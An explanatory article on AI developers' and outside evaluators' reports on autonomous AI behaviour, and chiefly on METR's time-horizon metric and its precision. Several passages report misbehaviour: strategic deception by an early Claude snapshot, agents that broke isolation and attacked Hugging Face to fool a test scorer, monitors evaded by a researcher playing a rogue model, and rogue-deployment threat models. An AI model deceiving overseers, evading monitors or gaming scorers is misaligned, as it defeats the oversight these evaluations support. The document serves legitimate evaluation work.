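# Reports on autonomous AI behaviour by AI developers and outside evaluators, and how to read them

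## What are these reports, and who writes them?

Reports on autonomous AI behaviour are technical documents about what AI systems do when they work for long stretches without a person directing each step. The companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models write some of them, and independent research groups and government institutes write the rest. The authors try to establish how much a model can do by itself, and whether it deceives the people it works for, sabotages their work or goes beyond what they have allowed. Some reports accompany a model's release, while others cover half a year at one company or a single week in which something went wrong.

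Outsiders depend on these reports because a few companies hold much of the evidence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that some of the information behind its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it withholds this information from the public, shows it to outside evaluators and has them publish their conclusions. Readers of such a report are therefore often trusting someone's judgement of material they cannot inspect.

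### The authors

Four developers come up most often. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, Anthropic makes the Claude models, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Muse models.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do unsupervised and judges how much risk they pose. It began as ARC Evals and became a separate organisation in December 2023. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though the companies give it access to their models and free usage. Apollo Research specialises in *scheming*, by which it means a model covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The UK AI Security Institute is a British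 government body that tests frontier models.

These groups often examine the same model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about their safety practices, that five outside groups had tested its o3 model: METR, Apollo Research, the firm Pattern Labs, the British institute and its American counterpart.

### The vocabulary, on one example

A chatbot asked to make a slow program run faster would reply with advice, while an *agent* would open the files, change some code, run the program, check the timing and try again, perhaps for hours. The model only produces text, so it needs a *scaffold*, which is ordinary software that carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results to it. Most current models also write out some reasoning before they act, called the *chain of thought*, and evaluators read it for clues about what the model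 is doing. In this example, the model might write that it could edit the timing script to make any program look fast.

Whether the agent could rewrite the timing script without anyone noticing is a question about *capability*, and whether it does so when its instructions ask only for a faster program is a question about *propensity*. The two are easy to confuse. When Apollo Research tested GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, in February 2026, the model scored almost perfectly on tasks that called for sabotaging AI research, and did better than the people Apollo compared it with. This is a finding about capability, and it doesn't show that the model tends to sabotage research when the task doesn't call for it.

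A capability score also depends on *elicitation*, testers' efforts to bring out a model's full ability through better prompts, better tools or a larger computing budget. If the agent in the example fails because its scaffold cuts it off after ten minutes, the failure is poor evidence about what the model can do. Checking elicitation matters more for low scores than for high ones, because a model that succeeds despite poor elicitation has still succeeded, provided it did not cheat.

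The version of a model that testers receive may differ from the one released. Developers save copies of a model at many points during training, and each copy is called a *checkpoint*, or snapshot. In May 2025 Apollo Research found that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Further training can change such behaviour before release, so the finding may not apply to the model that customers received.

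A *threat model* is an account of how an AI system would cause harm, including what it does, the steps it takes, and what would have to be true for it to succeed. Without one, readers can't tell from a test score how dangerous a system is. For example, faster programs are harmless in most hands, but an agent that can quietly falsify measurements is more worrying if its job is to measure the safety of the next model.

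Most work on autonomous behaviour concerns three threats. The first is automated AI research, in which AI systems do so much of AI development that safeguards can't keep up with the growth in capabilities. The second is self-replication, in which a model copies itself to machines outside its developer's control and obtains the money or computing power to keep running. METR's recent work uses the related idea of a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, possibly on the developer's own computers. The third is sabotage from inside the developer, where agents already write code and run experiments. These agents could spoil safety research or tamper with the training of their successors.

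System cards and risk reports also cover biological and chemical weapons and hacking. The usual worry there is that a person will misuse the model, and the reports use a different kind of evidence.

### Six kinds of document

| Document | Author | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Developer | What did tests of this model show, and what safeguards does it have? |
| Report on one model | Evaluator | What can this model do, or what does it tend to do, on the evaluator's own tests? |
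| Risk report | Developer | How much danger do the company's models pose, and what is the argument for that answer? |
| Review of a risk report | Evaluator | Does the developer's evidence support its conclusion? |
| Company-wide assessment | Evaluator | What could agents inside the company do, and would anyone stop them? |
| Incident investigation | Evaluator or developer | What did the agents do on this occasion, and how did it come about? |

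A model's system card and the outside evaluator's report on it overlap, since developers often print a summary of the outside findings in the card. Apollo Research lists sixteen rounds of testing for the system cards of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between August 2024 and July 2026. METR lists fifteen reports on individual models or small groups of models, from March 2023 to September 2026. It worked with the developer on twelve of them. The other three cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. The best-known figure in METR's reports is the time horizon, which is roughly the length of task a model can manage, measured by how long the task takes a human.

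Many of the verdicts only compare one model with others. In July 2026 Apollo Research reported no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol poses a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with. That comparison doesn't show how safe the other models are. Testing can also end without a verdict, as in February 2026, when Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

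Unlike a system card, a risk report is an argument. The developer describes a threat, combines test results, observations from daily use and facts about its safeguards, and concludes that the risk is, say, "low". Anthropic published its second periodic risk report in August 2026. According to a cybersecurity commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it is 186 pages long and covers February to July. Anthropic rated four threat models and raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz was sceptical of the format at first but changed his mind because Anthropic had disclosed a lot that it could have withheld, some of it alarming. His new view was conditional on the company not silently leaving out the worst information.

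Outside reviewers test such arguments, and they can accept a conclusion while rejecting the case for it. METR (2026) did this in May, when it reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research. Anthropic rested part of its case on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, when AI could dangerously speed up research well before that point. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

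The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A company-wide assessment is based on the premise that the same model can be more or less dangerous depending on where it runs and who is watching. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three reasons why testing a finished model just before release is not enough. First, some of the worst risks may arise while the developer is using the model internally, often long before the public gets it. Second, risk also depends heavily on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where agents run.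 Third, models may recognise that they are being tested.

METR carried out the first assessment of this sort in February and March 2026 and published it in May as the *Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they use them. According to METR's *Progress Report March - June 2026*, the researchers examined what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether safeguards would stop them. To test the safeguards, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model. This produced two findings that testing a model by itself could not have. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's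 notes and brainstorming, the nearest human equivalent of a chain of thought.

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

An assessment can also focus on one threat at one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR used about eleven weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. Chan and Huamani report that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can see the estimate but not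 most of the evidence behind it.

Some reports investigate a specific incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, largely to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their investigation addressed seven questions, mostly about a single week. It did not cover earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat.

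Given those limits, investigators can describe in detail what the agents did and how they reasoned, but can explain little about why training produced agents that behave this way. METR itself has called for deeper inquiries. According to the technology news site The Decoder, these would require researchers to rerun the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes.

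### From single models to whole companies

The oldest entry in METR's list dates from March 2023, when the team, then called ARC Evals, tested whether GPT-4 and an early Claude could copy themselves and gather resources. OpenAI traces its support for independent tests on early checkpoints to the same GPT-4 launch. After an international summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks describing how they would manage catastrophic risks, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe that new legislation increasingly builds reporting requirements on these frameworks. For some time, though, reports still usually accompanied the release of a model. Anthropic's pilot report, the subject of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), departed from this pattern. It covered the use of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 inside the company as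 well as outside it, and Anthropic meant its conclusion to hold for some future models too. The first *Frontier Risk Report* followed in May 2026, and the Hugging Face attack took place two months later. Apollo Research argued in September that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught that attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four outside groups that will work within the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes its share of the work as six people studying for four months whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls during training, testing and internal use.

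## What is a time horizon, and how is it calculated?

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. In January 2026, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two months earlier.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon because ordinary benchmarks stop distinguishing between models as the models improve. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, usually of similar difficulty. Models fail almost all of them at first and pass almost all of them a few years later, so no single benchmark can put GPT-2 (2019) and a current model on one scale. The time a human takes to do a task provides such a scale, because it applies to a three-second question as well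 as to a day of research.

### Choosing the tasks

METR takes its tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) contains problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours each. Models from before 2023 failed everything that takes a person more than a minute, so METR also wrote 66 questions, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), about single steps in software work that take between one and 30 seconds. Suite 1.1, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks: 157 from HCAST, five from RE-Bench and the 66 SWAA questions.

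One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names, and a one-minute task is to look up a fact on Wikipedia. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs on a graphics processor, with the goal of making it 30 times as fast.

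A program scores every task, which rules out work whose quality only a person can judge. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, says the tasks focus on software partly because software work is easy to check this way. He adds that METR's main threat models depend on software, hacking and AI research skills, and that developers concentrate on the same areas. He agrees that a measure based on what developers work hardest at will overestimate what their models can do elsewhere.

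METR keeps about 85% of the suite private, to reduce the chance that models have trained on the tasks.

### Timing people

For the original paper, METR used more than 800 timed human attempts, or *baselines*, totalling 2,529 hours. Contractors with about five years' relevant experience on average attempted the longer tasks. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents, recorded their screens, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the others. METR staff answered the SWAA questions on a web page that timed them until they chose an answer.

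METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Rein says METR does this because some people take several times as long as others, and it doesn't want one slow attempt to dominate. In a note on the metric's limits, published by METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors estimates that ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer.

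People's failed attempts don't count toward the measured times. In the original study, only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. If someone gives up after six hours, the task would probably take them longer than that, and statisticians can use this information through survival analysis, which comes from medicine. METR hasn't used survival analysis, partly because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty, and partly because it requires more attempts per task. Including the failures this way would make the measured times longer.

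In RE-Bench, by contrast, participants tried to get the best result they could, so METR fixes the human time at eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours.

Many tasks have no usable measurement of how long they take a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) count about four human attempts at a typical task, but find that METR relies on an expert's estimate for 29% of tasks. Measured times are scarcest for the longest tasks, and METR has them for only five of the 31 tasks in suite 1.1 that take eight hours or more.

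Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, pointed out to Rein that the time a task takes people doesn't reflect how few of them can do it. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, and solving a simple differential equation may take about as long for someone who knows how. The two tasks would get similar human times, though far fewer people can do the second. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out this kind of difficulty, since models already answer exam questions that very few people can answer, yet still fail at errands. On this view, time is closer to a measure of how many actions a task requires, although Rein called that idea "mushy" and said the question was open. A long horizon is therefore weak evidence about how much expertise a model has.

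### Running the model

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current figures, describes how METR tests a new model. Staff first run the model on a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. In the original study, for example, OpenAI's o1 struggled to use its tools, so METR gave it a slightly different scaffold. METR calculates the horizon from a separate, larger set of tasks, because tuning the scaffold on the test tasks would overstate the model's ability.

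METR puts more effort into some models than others. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks each on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran the other models with at most minor changes to the same scaffold. They describe their results as a reasonable lower bound.

Computing budget is part of elicitation too. Models read and write text in fragments called *tokens*, and METR stops each run at a limit on tokens and time. A model that was still making progress at the limit might have succeeded with more, so METR checks afterwards whether the budget was sufficient. Its method page doesn't state the limits, so a reader can't check that judgement there. The original study had plenty of room to spend more, since over 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what Kwa and colleagues estimated an engineer would cost for the same task, at about $144 an hour.

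Until suite 1.1, METR ran its tests on Vivaria, software it built in 2023. It then moved to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. The change gave METR a chance to see how much its set-up matters, and it compared five models on the old suite of 170 tasks under both systems.

| Model | 50% horizon on Vivaria (minutes) | 50% horizon on Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
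| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose by 42 minutes with the move, the largest change in the table, but the difference was not statistically significant when METR compared the scores task by task. Only GPT-4o and o3 showed a significant difference, and both did better on Vivaria. METR took this as reasonable evidence that those two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. The effect was not clear on the new suite, where o3's time horizon was 116 minutes on Vivaria and 119 on Inspect.

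Changing the tasks affected the measured horizons more than changing the software did. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes on the old suite to 214 minutes on suite 1.1, and METR attributes the changes between suites mainly to the tasks and to chance variation in the runs. Anyone comparing two models should check that both figures come from the same suite.

METR now runs each model six times on every task (the original study used about eight) and marks each run as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, such as how far the agent reduced an error, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance, and partial progress below that mark usually earns no credit. Staff then use language models, keyword searches and their own reading to look for runs in which the model may have cheated. Several people review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score. The whole process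 takes at least one to two weeks.

### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time for each task and a set of passes and failures for each model. It fits a curve that gives the probability of success as the tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task and h is the model's 50% horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half. Because the formula uses log₂, the probability depends on how many doublings separate t from h, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from four hours to eight.

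The slope b controls how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by exp(b). METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if b is below 0.25 for more than half the models, which means that doubling the task length multiplies their odds of failure by less than 1.28. METR considers the link between the time a task takes humans and model success too weak in these cases for a horizon to be meaningful.

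METR's own formula uses natural logarithms instead of log₂, so its slope, β, is b divided by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), but the curve is the same. For each model separately, METR chooses the h and slope that make the observed passes and failures most probable, as it explains in a note on its modelling assumptions (METR, 2026).

The suite has about 80 families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, and a family can have as many as 20 members. In the fit, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, which limits how much repeated credit a model gets for a single skill, such as solving crosswords. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of a quarter, so the family counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

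METR calculates the uncertainty interval with a *bootstrap*, which imitates drawing a new task suite repeatedly. A program picks task families at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, then picks tasks within those families and runs within those tasks in the same way. It recalculates the weights, fits the curve and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. The interval reflects chance variation in which tasks the suite contains and how the runs went, but not errors in the human times. METR's reports on single models also give an interval and a best estimate. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the interval was 75 to 350 minutes and the best estimate was 162 minutes.

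### A worked example

You can reconstruct a model's curve from its published 50% and 80% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5 on suite 1.1, METR's 50% horizon was 320 minutes and its 80% horizon was about 42 minutes.

At 80% success the odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The two horizons differ by a factor of 320/42, or about 7.6, which is 2.93 doublings. So b = 1.386 / 2.93, or about 0.47, which means each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.6. Given h and b, the formula predicts the chance of success on a task of any length.

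| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 23 seconds | 99% |
| 13 minutes | 90% |
| 42 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 66% |
| 5 hours 20 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 32% |
| 41 hours | 20% |

The predicted success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. It is still about a third for tasks three times as long as the horizon, but a 90% success rate requires tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The last row is an extrapolation, because no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

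These inputs predate March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in the fit. A penalty term had been making every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The arithmetic is the same with the corrected figures.

The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same curve, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results at one end affect predictions at the other. METR notes that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on very hard tasks, because the curve has to flatten to fit the new successes.

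The shape of the curve is also an assumption. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, compares METR's curve with one on which success decays exponentially with human time, as if every extra minute carried the same risk of failure. The two curves gave similar model rankings and horizons of similar magnitude, but they can diverge away from the 50% point. An exponential curve that passed through 50% at 320 minutes would put the 80% horizon at 103 minutes instead of 42, and success on 16-hour tasks at 12.5% instead of 32%.

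Nguyen and Fithian tested a related assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from data on 26 models, without assuming its form, and found it close to METR's assumption over most of the range. Between two and 30 minutes, however, longer tasks were hardly any harder for models. By their estimate, a model needs a much smaller improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

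### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

A business deciding what to delegate to an agent might care more about the 23-second figure than the 320-minute one. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, and the example shows why. Tasks of 23 seconds fall among the 66 SWAA questions, which are multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank items from only five families. If one of those questions were faulty, a perfect model would score only 98.5%.

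METR says that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with errors in well under 1% of them. A less diverse suite might leave out the kind of task that a model fails in real use. If more of the tasks had errors, every model's score could be limited to 98%, and its 99% horizon would then be zero. The logistic curve is also least reliable at this success level, because it predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, while METR finds that models occasionally fail even tasks that should be very easy.

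The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. People can't use this guess about the trend to work out how long a task they can safely delegate today.

### Common misreadings

A horizon of 320 minutes describes the difficulty of the tasks, measured by how long they take people, not how long the model can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. They often write code in one go and need to look up less. METR doesn't publish agents' running times, which vary with the computing provider and the set-up. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could work on them at once.

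Models fail some tasks much shorter than their time horizon and succeed at some much longer than it, so the horizon isn't an upper limit on the length of task they can complete. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* introduces it as the duration of the "longest task that the model can complete", but describes the method correctly further down.

The 50% success rate at a model's time horizon is an average across tasks, and the model's chance of success on a single task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon at the time was 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a failed task will therefore often not help, and a user's experience with one kind of two-hour task may be a poor guide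 to another.

The human times used for comparison come from skilled people who are new to the project. METR's contractors know their field but have never seen the code before, and METR suggests thinking of a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor 320 minutes would take a maintainer between 18 and 64 minutes. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The comparison used only five problems, so the exact ratios aren't very reliable.

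An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do a person's full day of work, or replace that person. METR points out that most jobs involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that no program could score. Some work is also worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon may not halve the supervision an agent needs, because an agent that needs help half as often may need more help each time.

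A time horizon describes how a model performs on a particular set of tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* treats its horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on which people were timed and which problems were chosen. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found fairly similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, where poor perception holds models back. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

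## How precise are time-horizon figures?

METR knows the trend across models much more precisely than any one model's horizon, so a reader has to judge the two separately. The estimate for a strong 2026 model could be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction. The *doubling time*, which is how long the best models' horizon takes to double, hardly changes when outsiders re-analyse the same data, though it does change with the choice of tasks and years.

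### One model's horizon

In early 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. METR had first reported about 14.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and lowered this to 12 within weeks, when it corrected the curve fit in March. In May METR put Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. On the same day it added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite.

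Suite 1.1 has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably, so few tasks remained that could distinguish it from a better model. This problem is called *saturation*, and it starts well before a model passes every task.

The interval is narrower when a model has not saturated the task suite. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon mostly passes the suite's many shorter tasks and mostly fails its many longer ones. The curve must fall through 50% between the two groups, which leaves little room for the estimate to vary.

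Now suppose the model improves until it fails only about half of the longest tasks. The 50% point is now at the edge of the suite, where there are few tasks, and there are none beyond 30 hours. The model no longer reliably fails any group of long tasks, which would have kept the right-hand end of the curve low. In some of the bootstrap's imitation suites, most of the long tasks happen to be ones the model solves. The fitted curve is then still above 50% at 30 hours, so the horizon is extrapolated beyond the longest task and can come out at 60 hours or higher. Other imitation suites contain more of the failures, and their curves cross 50% within the range of real tasks, which limits how low the horizon can go. The interval therefore extends much further above the estimate than below it. For Opus 4.6, the lower limit is less than half the estimate and the upper limit is five and a half times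 the estimate.

A shallow curve makes the horizon estimate even less precise. If the slope calculated earlier for Claude Opus 4.5 stays the same, raising the success rate on tasks at the horizon by ten percentage points, equivalent to roughly three of the 31 long tasks, multiplies the horizon by about 1.8.

Running the model more often on the same tasks would not make the estimate much more precise, because repeated attempts usually give the same result. Nguyen and Fithian find that a model's attempts at a task all pass or all fail in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Adding tasks does help. METR reports that when the number of long tasks rose from 14 to 31 in suite 1.1, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But the estimate for Opus 4.6, released weeks later, was no more precise than the one for Opus 4.5 had been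 before the tasks were added.

Very short tasks also affect the horizon of a model that has saturated the task suite. In a research note, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although the altered record was better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Occasional failures on trivial tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. If the suite had many tasks of 50 or 100 hours that the model failed, those failures would constrain the curve at long task lengths, and a few failures on easy tasks would matter less.

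### Errors outside the interval

The interval leaves out large errors in the human times. METR estimates in its note that 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. For example, *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data list the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

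Noise of this size doesn't cancel out among the longest tasks. The tasks with the longest estimates include some that really are long and some that someone overestimated. The longest tasks are therefore shorter on average than METR's estimates, and the models that pass them get horizons that are too high. METR tried to correct for this with a method called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). It adds extra noise to the human times, measures how much the horizon rises, and extends the trend backwards to guess the horizon with no noise. The guess is rough. In METR's simulations, extra noise about as large as the noise already present sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

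The same note recalculates Opus 4.6's horizon under several other choices that METR could reasonably have made.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| As published after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h |
| Human times adjusted for noise | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

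METR suspects that the drop on private tasks mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can matter. Nearly all of the difference comes from the RE-Bench tasks, which involve optimising code, something Opus 4.6 does unusually well. The drop could also mean that the model had trained on the public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that it had memorised the RE-Bench tasks.

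In response to concerns about its modelling, METR says that reasonable alternatives mostly give figures inside the published interval, and that the choice of tasks, which the interval covers, is a larger source of error. The figures in the table are all inside the interval, though the last only just is. But every alternative in the table lowers the figure, so a reader who has only the headline number has reason to suspect that it is too high.

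Other corrections raise the estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in November, raised horizons by 28% to 47% by accounting for people's failed attempts as well as their successes. Including the random uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by only 14%. A systematic error would have a larger effect. If METR's contractors as a group were too fast or too slow by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

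The intervals also leave out decisions about how to score cheating, which matter most for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How fast horizons grow

METR has published several doubling times, and they differ mainly in the years and tasks they cover.

| Models included | Task suite | Doubling time (days) | 95% interval (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | First suite | 196 | 162–223 |
| Since 2023 | First suite | 165 | 129–211 |
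| Since 2023 | Suite 1.1 | 131 | 107–161 |
| Since 2024 | First suite | 109 | not given |
| Since 2024 | Suite 1.1 | 89 | not given |

A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the time horizon by 3.6 in a year, while a doubling time of 131 days multiplies it by about 7 and one of 89 days by about 17.

Even so, each of these doubling times is more certain than the horizon of any recent model. Six and a half years contain about 12 doublings of 196 days. If the newest model's horizon were wrong by a factor of two, a line drawn from the first model to the last would cover 11 or 13 doublings instead, and the doubling time would be about 215 or 180 days. Two years contain only five or six doublings of 131 days, so the same error would change the doubling time to about 160 or 110 days. METR fits its line to all the models, so one wrong horizon matters less than this, but it still changes a trend over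 a short period much more than one over a long period.

Errors that affect all tasks by the same proportion don't change the doubling time. If every human time were twice too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, including those that changed the horizons themselves a great deal. The March correction cut Opus 4.6's horizon by about a sixth, while the doubling time since 2023 went from 131 days to about 129, by Metavert's account.

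An error that grows or shrinks with task length can distort the trend, because newer models get their horizons from longer tasks. In a note on the metric's limits, METR argues that even this would have little effect over the whole period, since task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, but concedes that it could matter for 2025 alone. Most long tasks have no timed attempts, so if METR's staff systematically misjudge how long these tasks take, they could also be misjudging how much progress sped up that year. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't confirm or rule out. If so, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, recent horizons would be too low, and true growth would be faster than the published figure.

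The doubling time, like the horizon itself, depends on the task suite. When METR moved to suite 1.1, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower figures for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend steeper, so the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. The new value lies inside the old interval, but this doesn't show that the change was due to chance. METR points out that the interval describes what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of theirs. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

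METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. That is just inside the interval that suite 1.1 gave for growth since 2023, so it is weak evidence that growth has sped up further. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the old suite, along with more open-ended tasks, some of which test judgement.

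Longer tasks address the shortage at the top of the scale, but they are the hardest to time. Each measurement requires paying someone for weeks of work, and the attempt counts only if the person succeeds. If METR's estimates for the new tasks are as noisy as its old ones, a task listed at 100 hours could easily take 25 or 400. The appendix on difficulty estimation and baselining by Kinniment and colleagues is therefore a good place to start when comparing the new horizons with the old.

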